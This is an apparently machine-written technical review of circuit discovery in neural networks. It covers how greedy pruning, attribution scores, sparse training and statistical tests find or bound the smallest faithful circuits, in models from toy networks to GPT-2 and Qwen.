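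An exact solver barely improved faithfulness on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Nikankin and colleagues attributed this to the scores. Khadka's results support that explanation, since changing the performance measure used to compute the scores changed which behaviours failed, although some failed either way.

This makes Sun's rule of keeping the top 200 look less safe. In GPT-2 small, 200 would be more than enough for acronyms or gendered pronouns, but far too few for syllogisms. Sun studied a different model and mostly arithmetic, so this doesn't directly contradict Sun's findings, but it shows that one cutoff can't suit every behaviour.

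### When the order of removal matters

Greedy methods can also go wrong when every test is accurate, as in the example from the section on hardness, with a ten-vertex clique and 45 separate edges. Its network has 192 neurons: 100 for vertices, 90 for edges, one input and one output. An edge neuron is active only if both its vertex neurons are, and the output is 1 if at least 45 edge neurons are active.

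Suppose a greedy pass works back from the output, as ACDC does, and tries the clique's edge neurons first:

1. It removes all 45 of them, because the separate edges are enough to keep the output at 1.
2. It then tries the separate edge neurons and keeps them all, because removing any one would leave 44.
3. It removes the ten vertex neurons of the clique, which no longer do anything, and keeps the other 90.

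The pass ends with the circuit of 137 neurons, all of them necessary. If it had tried the separate edges first, it would have removed them and their 90 vertex neurons and ended at the minimum of 57.

Trying many random orders wouldn't help much. If the pass tests the edge neurons in random order, it removes the first 45 and keeps the last 45. About half of the neurons it keeps will belong to separate edges, and each of these needs two vertex neurons of its own, so the average circuit has about 102 neurons. The pass would reach 57 only if the last 45 were exactly the clique's edges, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^26.

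A good heuristic can do much better than chance here. Each of the clique's vertex neurons feeds nine edge neurons, while each of the others feeds only one, so attribution scores based on the total that reaches the output neuron would be higher for the clique's neurons. A pruning pass that tested vertex neurons first, starting with the lowest scores, would remove the 90 unneeded ones and end with the smallest faithful circuit. No efficient rule can do this for every network unless P equals NP, but one might usually work.

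The order of testing also affects results on trained networks. Conmy and colleagues used ACDC on a two-layer transformer with 305 connections to study induction, in which a model continues a sequence of text that appeared earlier. ACDC gave better results when it tested the heads within each layer in ascending rather than descending numerical order, although the numbers are only labels.

Some measures make the result depend more on the order in which components are tested. Conmy and colleagues also tried a rule that compared the circuit's logit difference on IOI with the full model's, which is about 3.55. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When it is above the model's, the rule can discard a helpful component that it would otherwise keep, so the result depends on when that component is tested. This is partly why they recommend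 KL divergence, which increases with any departure from the model's predictions.

### When either of two parts is enough

Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose x and y are each 1 when present and 0 when ablated, and a network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y).

The output is 1 if either part is present and 0 if both are missing, so the two parts form an OR gate. A greedy search removes whichever part it tests first, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. It then keeps the remaining part, because removing it would change the output to 0.

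Methods that score parts individually can omit both x and y. Removing either one alone has no effect, so each gets an ablation score of 0. Their gradients are also 0, because 1 − x − y equals −1 when both parts are present, and small changes don't bring it above zero. Any part with a positive score therefore ranks higher. If k is too small to include every part, the circuit may leave out both x and y and fail.

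Integrated gradients can solve this if both parts change together. As x and y fall from 1 to 0, the slope is zero for the first half and 1 for the second, so each part scores 0.5. But the scores don't show that either part alone would be enough, and a circuit that includes both is larger than necessary.

Conmy and colleagues tested three methods on a tiny transformer they built with an OR gate. ACDC kept one of the gate's two inputs, a gradient-based score for attention heads kept neither, and a learned mask kept one along with several unnecessary components. The researchers treat ACDC's result as a failure because the correct description of the gate includes both inputs, but the result is right if the aim is to find the smallest faithful circuit.

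Greedy search does less well when the alternatives differ in size. Suppose a behaviour can run through either a single component or a separate chain of 20, and the search tests the single component first. It removes that component and must then keep the whole chain, because removing any part of it would now break the behaviour. With a longer chain, the resulting circuit would be even larger than the one-component minimum.

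### Whether ACDC finds only quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard, because it runs in polynomial time. They think it still gives interesting results in some cases because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can share some useful properties with minimal ones. In their view, this also explains why its circuits can be unfaithful on other inputs, contain unneeded parts and vary with the task and settings.

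The argument from running time is narrower than it seems because it doesn't cover subset-minimal circuits with no size limit. A single greedy pass can find such a circuit when the faithfulness test is monotone.

A greedy pass also removes much more than quasi-minimality requires. In the 192-neuron example, suppose we remove only nine of the clique's ten vertex neurons. None of the clique's edge neurons can now be active, so the output depends on all 45 separate edges, and removing any of them would break the circuit. The remaining 183 neurons are therefore quasi-minimal, even though 46 of them do nothing. A greedy pass would remove those 46 and reach 137 neurons or fewer. In the image experiments by Hadad and colleagues, it also found smaller circuits than the binary search did.

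But when the test isn't monotone, the circuit a greedy pass returns may not satisfy even this weak condition. Hadad and colleagues prove only that the pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. If the empty circuit is unfaithful, the pass must eventually keep a component because removing it would break faithfulness. The circuit is quasi-minimal at that moment, but later removals can make the component unnecessary.

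Suppose three components add 4, 4 and −2 to the output, for a total of 6, and a circuit is faithful if its output is within 3 of that total.

| Step | Output without the component | Distance from 6 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the first 4 | 2 | 4 | Keep |
| Test the second 4 | 2 | 4 | Keep |
| Test the −2 | 8 | 2 | Remove |

When the pass ends, both 4s remain in the circuit. Removing either one would now leave an output of 4, which is faithful, so the circuit has no breaking point. It isn't quasi-minimal, locally minimal or subset-minimal, and it is twice the minimum size. ACDC's rule would make the same choices if D were the distance from 6 and τ were 3.

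Adolfi and colleagues are therefore right that ACDC comes with no strong guarantee, but quasi-minimality is a poor description of what it does. A greedy pass achieves much more than quasi-minimality if the test is monotone, and may achieve less if it isn't. These results don't apply directly to ACDC, because it limits the damage from each removal instead of testing every circuit against a fixed tolerance.

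Part of this takes little compute to fix. ACDC used 6,590 forward passes to find its circuit of 163 connections for subject–verb agreement. Testing each of those connections once more, against a fixed tolerance, would take only 163. Repeating the test until no single connection could be removed would take at most 13,366 passes, even if each round removed only one, and the resulting circuit would be locally minimal. Extra rounds can't improve the 137-neuron circuit, though, because none of its neurons can be removed. To get down to 57 neurons, a search would have to put back neurons it had already removed.

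## The proposal to train models whose circuits are small

The methods in the previous two sections search a trained network without changing it. Other researchers would rather train the network to have small circuits. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, argue that even a search that faithfully recovered a model's algorithm might return something too complex to understand, because ordinary training does nothing to favour simple algorithms. If training favours small circuits, a heuristic may be enough to find them, and researchers may be able to check them exhaustively. The drawbacks are a less capable or more expensive model and some doubt about which model the circuit explains.

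### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, and they reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

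The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. They searched for circuits with learned masks and mean ablation. The components of their graph are single neurons and channels, and each connection is one nonzero weight, so the graph is much finer than one of heads and layers. The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

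Some of that difference probably comes from how size is counted. The search removes components, but size is the number of connections among the components that remain. Nearly all possible connections exist in a dense model, while most are missing by design in a sparse one. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on small models trained on children's stories and counted components instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

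The circuits can be simple enough to describe completely. One decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and has 12 components and nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
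3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Using the circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than the circuit's small size is.

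Interpreting each circuit took roughly a day of work, including removing components that the search should have removed. The 16-fold figure therefore compares the smallest circuits the search found, which may not be the smallest that exist.

Sparse training doesn't necessarily remove redundancy either. *Sparse Transformer* examines a separate sparse model, in which ablating a circuit of 20 neurons cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold on 11 of 16 prompts. But on some prompts, much of the probability remained even without a small circuit that could produce the prediction by itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also finds that OpenAI's released sparse models use different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task.

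The main drawback of sparse models is the computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable, although enlarging it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its circuits. The researchers had been unable to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

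*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes two ways to reduce the compute required: training sparse models more efficiently, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a start on the second by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The method worked less well in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but two examples can't establish that they use the same circuits.

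### Making attention sparse after training

Draye and colleagues start from an existing model and make only its attention sparse. An attention head normally reads at least a little from every earlier position in the text. They add a gate to each of these links, which opens with a probability that depends on the two positions' contents. They then train the model to minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to

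CE ≤ τ,

where CE is the model's average error in predicting the next token and τ is a limit close to the original model's error. When the error is below the limit, training puts more weight on closing gates, and when the error is above it, training puts more weight on prediction.

They applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters. The sparse version of GPT-2 used 0.22 percent of its attention links, and the sparse version of OLMo used 0.44 percent. Prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo, and OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. Training on a single processor took one week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo.

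The researchers then ranked heads and links by their individual effects and kept the highest-ranked until they recovered 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. Across four combinations of task and model, the sparse versions needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. A large drop is unsurprising, since the training had removed more than 99.5 percent of all links. The number of heads is a better test because the training didn't penalise heads directly, and it fell by a smaller factor of 1.4 to 4.5. The method for finding these circuits is also heuristic, so it doesn't guarantee any grade of minimality.

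### Circuit Condensation

The other two methods make a whole model sparser and hope that its circuits shrink. *Circuit Condensation*, by Senthil Kumar, shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's computation. If z records which connections are open and θ is the adapter's weights, the aim is to minimise

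|z|, subject to acc(z, θ) ≥ acc_full − 0.05 and ρ(θ) ≤ 1.05.

Here |z| is the number of open connections, acc(z, θ) is the circuit's accuracy on the task, and acc_full is the accuracy with every connection open. ρ(θ) is the adapted model's perplexity on a varied set of prompts, divided by the original model's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the second condition limits the damage to the adapted model's other abilities.

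The method approaches this goal in rounds:

1. **Rank.** Score the open connections with a version of EAP-IG, the gradient-based method from the previous section.
2. **Prune.** Close the lowest-scoring 30 percent, so that they carry values from an altered prompt.
3. **Heal.** Train the adapter for up to 500 steps so that the remaining circuit matches the original model's output probabilities.
4. **Accept or restore.** Keep the cut if the circuit and the full adapted model both stay within the limits on separate data. Otherwise, go back to the last accepted state and try a cut half as large, down to 5 percent.

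In the healing step, Senthil Kumar trained the adapter to match the original model's probabilities, including its mistakes, rather than to give the right answers. Training on the right answers might have led the adapter to learn the task afresh through the remaining connections. Matching the probabilities makes this less likely, although it constrains only the outputs.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models, from GPT-2 small to a Qwen model with four billion parameters, and ran each of the 32 combinations three times. In 30 combinations, the condensed circuits were smaller than the circuits EAP-IG found in the original models. The average reduction was by a factor of 8.1, and the largest in a single run was by a factor of 316. The exceptions were subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 and Python documentation in the smallest Qwen model, where the condensed circuits were about twice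 as large.

| Behaviour | Connections in the condensed circuit, by model | Average reduction from EAP-IG | Small circuits with no smaller faithful subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4–169 | 17.7 times | 2 of 7 |
| Induction | 3–404 | 18.2 times | 6 of 6 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 125–1,054 | 5.1 times | None small enough to test |
| Python documentation | 3–1,877 | 2.7 times | 3 of 6 |

The circuits shrink because the weights change, not because the search is better. When Senthil Kumar ran the same procedure without the adapter, the circuits were larger than the condensed ones in 29 of 32 settings, by an average factor of 7.4, so repeated ranking and pruning achieved little by itself. Healing without pruning hardly changed the spread of the EAP-IG scores, so the method needs both pruning and healing. The effect was also specific to the chosen behaviour. After condensation for IOI, the same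 frozen search found IOI circuits typically 16 times smaller than before, but circuits for the other three behaviours typically stayed the same size.

### How minimal the condensed circuits are

Senthil Kumar calls 11 of the 19 exhaustively tested circuits "exactly minimal", meaning subset-minimal, as defined in the first section, on the prompts tested. Seven of the other eight could lose only one to three connections. The eighth had 12 connections in total, but three of them were enough.

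The successes are mostly in very small circuits, with a median of three connections. All 12 tested circuits for induction and documentation came from the two Gemma models, which compress unusually well. Healing tended to improve their perplexity, so the limit on lost ability rarely stopped the pruning. Without these two models, the average advantage over EAP-IG falls from 8.1 to 5.8 times.

Elsewhere, circuits often stopped shrinking before the behaviour began to suffer. On the documentation task, accuracy typically stayed at 100 percent until the perplexity limit ended the search. Senthil Kumar also tried training the adapter and the choice of connections together, without rounds. This method found no acceptable circuit in 20 of 32 settings, but it beat condensation in five. For IOI in GPT-2, it found a circuit of five connections, compared with 58 for condensation.

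Changing the weights also changes what "smallest" means. The hardness proofs define a minimum circuit for one fixed network. Training an adapter widens the search to every network the adapter can produce, and a different training method may reach one with a smaller circuit. The 58-connection circuit may well be close to the minimum for its own adapted model, but training can produce much smaller ones.

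### Whether the circuit describes the original model

A small circuit in a retrained model explains that model, but the original may work differently. Draye and colleagues largely accept this objection. They aim to reorganise the computation, so they expect the circuits to differ. On IOI and the year-comparison task, only about 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads in GPT-2 were the same before and after retraining.

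Senthil Kumar also argues that condensed circuits still describe the model they started from. One piece of evidence is that the condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 percent of unseen test prompts, with a median divergence of 0.215 between the circuits' output probabilities and the model's. For IOI in GPT-2, the divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate circuit from the original model. These results show that the training generalised to new prompts, but the healing step minimises this same divergence, and two different mechanisms could produce similar outputs.

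EAP-IG's circuits in the original models also contained a median of 100 percent of the condensed circuits' connections, while a random selection would contain about 8 percent. But condensation begins by discarding the connections that EAP-IG scores lowest in the original model, so the method itself produces much of this overlap.

Predicting the original model's errors is a harder test. Senthil Kumar used the margin between a circuit's scores for the right and wrong answers to rank prompts by how likely the original model was to fail on them. The median ranking score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.894 for condensed circuits and 0.645 for EAP-IG circuits with the same number of connections. The condensed circuits did better in 10 of the 11 settings with enough suitable errors, all of them on agreement or induction. But this comparison favours condensation, because cutting an EAP-IG circuit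 to that size can leave it too small to do the task. At their full size, the EAP-IG circuits had a median of 0.981, so the larger circuit is the better choice for a researcher who mainly wants to predict the original model's mistakes.

IOI allows a comparison with a mechanism that other researchers had already mapped, the published circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2.

| | Condensed circuit | EAP-IG circuit at the same accuracy |
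|---|---|---|
| Connections | 58 | 256 |
| Heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads with a documented role | 17 | 25 |
| Heads without one | 7 | 36 |

A much higher proportion of the condensed circuit's heads are documented, but it misses nine of the 26 documented heads, while the EAP-IG circuit misses only one. Three of the nine are backup heads, which mainly take over when others fail. Senthil Kumar concludes that the condensed circuit is a sufficient part of the published mechanism and not a reconstruction of it.

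Another experiment tested whether the heads did the jobs that the published account gives them. Senthil Kumar changed the information passing through one group of documented heads and checked whether the answer changed as the account predicts. It did in 93 percent of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5 percent in the EAP-IG circuit and 64.5 percent in the unmodified model. Senthil Kumar offers this as evidence that the condensed circuit keeps a known mechanism. The result also suggests that the condensed circuit is simpler than the original model, where other routes can probably preserve the answer when these heads are changed.

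The adapted models' perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose by a median of 9 percent and by about 70 percent in the worst case. The 5 percent limit did not prevent this because it applied only to a separate set of prompts. The circuits also depend on the ablation used to find them, and some fail completely under mean ablation.

None of this matters much to someone who plans to use the retrained model, because the circuit then only has to explain that model. But small circuits can fail at this too. Drori tested a weight-sparse model on prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and searched for circuits using only prompts where the two people had different genders. A circuit can get the pronoun right on these prompts by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model also did well when both people had the same gender, where only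 the first rule works. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target on the original prompts, but many of those circuits were wrong almost every time on the same-gender prompts.

The search could find a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself, and suspects that mean ablation would have produced more faithful circuits than the zero ablation these searches used. However, the mean-ablation circuits for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 100 components.

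## How close practical methods come to the smallest circuit in trained networks

The hardness proofs don't show how hard the search is in trained networks. If redundancy makes small faithful circuits common enough in these networks, even a crude search may find one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study that checked every circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found several that made no errors. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that small faithful circuits are so easy to find in trained networks, partly because earlier tests had found unnecessary components in published circuits.

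Deciding between these views requires knowing the size of the smallest circuit, which researchers in most studies cannot determine. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers rank the connections and keep the smallest number of top-ranked ones that reaches a target, generally at least 80 percent faithfulness. In a graph with 32,000 connections, this procedure considers only 32,000 nested circuits out of 2^32,000 possible ones. Comparisons between heuristics, such as Khadka's, show which circuit is smaller but not how much smaller either could be.

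### Needless connections in published circuits

Adolfi and colleagues had in mind tests such as those in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), which examined six circuits. Four came from earlier research on trained transformers: the IOI and year-comparison circuits in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and Python documentation in smaller models. The other two came from transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so their correct circuits were known.

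Removing almost any connection changes a circuit's output slightly, so the researchers needed a threshold for calling a connection unnecessary. They extended the circuit with a random path from input to output, which they assumed did nothing useful, then removed one of the connections this path had added and measured the change. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times to get a distribution of changes they could treat as negligible. A connection in the original circuit counted as necessary if removing it had a larger effect than at least 90 percent of these random removals. The circuit failed the test if the data showed, after a correction for testing many connections at once, that any of its connections fell below this threshold.

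The two compiled circuits and the induction circuit passed, while the IOI and year-comparison circuits failed. Shi and colleagues list the documentation circuit as passing in their main results, but in an appendix they count it among the failures and report that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones.

They then removed connections from the failed circuits, starting with those with the smallest individual effects. They could remove about half of the year-comparison circuit and about a fifth of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The published circuits were therefore at least roughly 2 and 1.25 times as large as the smallest circuits that would have done about as well.

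This is weak evidence that the search is hard. Researchers had found both circuits mostly by hand, to understand them, and a simple ranking was enough to shrink them. The result shows that nobody had pruned them thoroughly. A circuit that passes the test may still not be minimal, because the test removes only one connection at a time.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues gives more direct evidence about whether faithful circuits are common. They built random circuits by adding random paths until each reached a chosen size. The published IOI and year-comparison circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's connections. The probability that a random circuit did as well as the published one also roughly followed the probability that it contained the published one. If GPT-2 small had many other ways to do these tasks equally well, random circuits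 should have matched the published ones more often. To succeed on this model, a search therefore needs some guide to which connections matter.

### Every subset of 14 attention heads

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and two colleagues computed the smallest set of attention heads exactly for a restricted version of the problem. They used pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in which of two names occurs twice, so their answers differ. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those heads' outputs on the second. They did this only at the last token, where the model predicts the next word. The intervention succeeded if the model then ranked the second prompt's answer above the first's.

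If μ(S) is the proportion of prompt pairs on which a set S succeeds, the size they wanted was

M = the smallest |S| such that μ(S) > τ,

where τ is a threshold such as 0.9. For each model they selected the 14 heads with the largest individual effects on the answer scores, measured on 1,024 prompt pairs. They then tested all 16,384 subsets of those heads on 2,048 other pairs, which took 33.6 million interventions per model. One of the six models was GPT-2 small. The other five have the same architecture and came from a Stanford project that trained them with a single recipe, changing only the random seed.

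| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Best four | Heads needed at τ = 0.9 | At τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 2 | 3 |
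| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 2 | 2 |

A smaller set could have included heads outside the 14, so the researchers also tested every single head and all 10,296 pairs among the model's 144 heads. In GPT-2 small, no pair did better than 46.6 percent, so three is the true minimum at a threshold of 0.9. In each of the other five models, exactly one pair passed 90 percent, and both of its heads were among the 14. (The figure of four for GPT-2 small at 0.95 holds only within the 14, since the researchers didn't test every set of three.)

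Small sufficient sets are rare in the five seed models but not hard to find, which doesn't fit either expectation neatly. A random pair of heads would have a 1 in 10,296 chance of being the right one. Ranking heads by their individual effects narrows the search to 91 pairs, and the right pair is among them every time. Some structure in these networks other than an abundance of small solutions seems to help this heuristic.

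The sizes are exact only for the 2,048 prompt pairs. GPT-2 small's best set of three heads passes the threshold by half a percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.65 points. Over all possible prompts of this kind, the smallest circuit might have four heads in GPT-2 small and three in seeds 49 and 343.

The size of the smallest circuit can also change during training while accuracy barely changes. At a threshold of 0.95, the model from seed 21 needed two heads after 200,000 training steps, three at the next three checkpoints and two again at the end, while its accuracy stayed between 98.5 and 99.2 percent. The researchers found similar variation across 30 small recurrent networks that report, with perfect accuracy, whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s. They tested all 64 subsets of each network's six hidden units. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks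 needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Researchers therefore can't infer the size of one network's smallest circuit from that of another network that does the task equally well.

### Why three heads can do what a 26-head circuit does

The three heads in GPT-2 small do less than the 26-head IOI circuit by Wang and colleagues, so they are not a smaller alternative to it. The IOI circuit has to produce the answer with the rest of the model ablated. In the experiment with 14 heads, the rest of the model keeps running on the first prompt, so earlier heads still detect the repeated name and later heads still copy a name to the output. The chosen heads only have to carry enough information about the second prompt to change which name the later heads copy.

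The choice of heads fits this account. Eleven of the 14 belong to the published circuit, and the smallest sufficient set consists of three of its four "S-inhibition" heads, which direct later heads away from the repeated name. The information has to pass through these heads at the last token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a similar effect in circuits whose components work in series. Restoring components in a corrupted run identifies only the last one, although corrupting them in a working run identifies them all.

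The experiment is closer to the circuit patching problem of Adolfi and colleagues, except that later heads can respond to the change. Patching is also NP-hard in general, so it is informative that the instances in trained models were so manageable. But sizes of two and three don't show how many components a complete IOI circuit needs.

### How samples overstate success

The researchers could compute exact tables because they fixed a population of prompts and a small pool of heads. For most models they would have to estimate success rates from a sample. The obvious method, which is unreliable, is to test every candidate set of k heads on the same batch of prompts and conclude that k heads suffice if any set scores above the threshold. The researchers applied this rule to the six models with thresholds half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, so k heads were never enough. The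 rule still gave the wrong answer 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

At a true success rate of 90 percent, the standard error of an estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and still about 0.7 points with 2,000, so a half-point gap is hard to detect. Choosing the best of many candidates makes this worse, because the chosen set often scored well on that batch by chance. Small differences in reported circuit size can come from the sample of prompts, particularly when the best circuit barely passes.

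### One sufficient set or every smaller set

Researchers developed tests that limit the chance of a false claim to 5 percent, however long the experiment runs. Claiming that the smallest circuit has exactly k heads means claiming that some set of k heads suffices and that no smaller set does.

One good set is enough to prove the first part. The test works like a bet against the claim that the set's success rate is at most τ. For τ = 0.9, one version of the bet starts at 1. The researchers multiply it by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.056, after each success, and by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 0.9, the average multiplier is

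0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1,

so the bet doesn't grow on average, and at lower rates it shrinks. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the set really succeeds 97.5 percent of the time, the bet reaches 20 after about 85 interventions.

With several candidates, the researchers divide the initial stake among them and accept the claim when the total reaches 20. A single set can bring the total to 20 by itself, although its share must grow by a larger factor. Because the bets grow exponentially, having 106 candidates raises the number of interventions needed for the same set only from about 85 to about 216. The actual test combines several bets, since nobody knows the true rate in advance. An alternative test multiplies the evidence about all the candidates, so learning about the bad ones slows it down too. It needed 5 to 143 times as many interventions on the language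 models.

The cost depends mainly on how far the best set is above the threshold. If the gap is Δ, any test with this guarantee needs on average at least about

2τ(1 − τ) ln(20) / Δ²

interventions, so halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive. In the model from seed 81, the best pair succeeds 97.5 percent of the time, and the test typically needed 391 interventions to prove that two heads suffice at 0.9. In GPT-2 small, where the best three heads succeed 90.5 percent of the time, the corresponding claim took 93,916.

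For the second part, the researchers have to exclude every smaller set. They can exclude most sets after two failures in a row, because a set that worked on 90 percent of prompts would fail twice in a row only 1 percent of the time. Only sets near the threshold need hundreds of tests. The researchers also don't need a stricter standard when there are more sets. If the claim is false, some smaller set suffices, and they can wrongly accept the claim only if that set does badly enough for them to exclude it. The chance of this is at most 5 percent, however many other sets they test. But they still have to test every smaller set, so the number of tests grows with the number of sets.

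### Bounds for models of up to 7.6 billion parameters

The researchers ran both tests on seven newer instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, recalling a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions about an object's colour. They studied 16 combinations of model and task and again replaced heads only at the last token.

For each combination, they first looked for good sets with a heuristic called beam search. They took the heads with the largest individual effects, usually 32, and built sets one head at a time, usually keeping the six best sets at each size. Before testing, they wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads suffice" for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.98, along with the candidate sets and an estimate of the resources needed. They then ran the tests on new prompts. A set's success during the search didn't count as evidence, so they could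 use any search method without biasing the result.

They tested 223 claims and proved 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Every set they accepted also passed its threshold on a separate sample of prompts. For 89 percent of the proved claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted. All three failures were on the smallest model at a threshold of 0.98, where the best sets succeeded about 98.1 percent of the time and the budget of 200,000 interventions ran out.

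The table shows the bounds at a threshold of 0.9. A single number means that the upper and lower bounds agree.

| Model | Attention heads | IOI | Capitals | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 0.36 billion | 480 | 3 | 3–5 | Excluded (model fails the task) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 336 | 3–4 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 336 | 3–5 | 2 | 3 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 768 | 2–4 | 2–6 | 2–3 |
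| Granite 3.1, 2.5 billion | 1,280 | 2–4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 576 | 3–6 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion | 784 | 2–7 | – | – |

Beam search found a set of the smallest possible size in the six combinations with a single number, and it may have done so in the other ten. The researchers ruled out single heads in every model where this was needed, but they ruled out pairs only in models with at most 200,000 pairs, and they never tested sets of three. The lower bound therefore couldn't exceed three, even if the true minimum was larger. For IOI in the largest model, the search found a set of seven heads, which could be the minimum or as much as 3.5 times the minimum.

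They stopped there because of the computation required. Excluding every head on its own took between 672 and 2,560 interventions per model, and excluding every pair took between about 113,000 and 331,000. For one task in the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, excluding the pairs took almost as much computation as proving all 220 upper bounds together. That model has about 32 million sets of three heads, so excluding them would take about 63 million interventions even at two per set. To prove that its IOI set of six is the smallest, the researchers would also have to exclude about 5 × 10^11 sets of five.

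### Circuits with hundreds of connections

All these exact results concern sets small enough to search exhaustively. The experiments show that ranking heads by their individual effects is a good way to find two or three important heads at one position in the text. They don't test whether this ranking works when a circuit has hundreds of parts that can cancel or replace one another.

The upper bound should extend to such circuits without much difficulty. It needs only a record of successes and failures, so researchers could take a circuit from ACDC or any other search and prove that it passes a chosen threshold on a given distribution of prompts. The lower bound is harder to extend because there are so many circuits to exclude. GPT-2 small's graph has about 32,000 connections, which form about 500 million pairs. Excluding every pair would take at least a billion interventions and would prove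 only that a circuit needs at least three connections, while ACDC's circuit for subject–verb agreement has 163. There are about 10^292 ways to choose 100 connections from the graph, so nobody could raise the lower bound that far by testing circuits one at a time.

Other exact methods don't yet solve this problem. Hadad and colleagues computed their hitting-set bounds only for a network of 34 neurons, and Senthil Kumar's subset tests can't rule out a smaller circuit elsewhere in the model. For larger circuits, researchers can show that a circuit isn't the smallest by finding a smaller one, as Shi and colleagues did for IOI and Khadka did for several attribution circuits. If they don't find one, they can't tell whether the circuit is the smallest or their search missed a smaller one.

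## Whether minimality singles out one circuit

Even if researchers could always find a smallest faithful circuit, choosing the smallest would settle which circuit to report only if there were exactly one, and if it stayed the same however they counted components or tested faithfulness. In a very small network, researchers can check for other candidates directly, because a computer can list every circuit.

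### Every circuit in a small XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a perceptron with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR. They then ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that made no errors.

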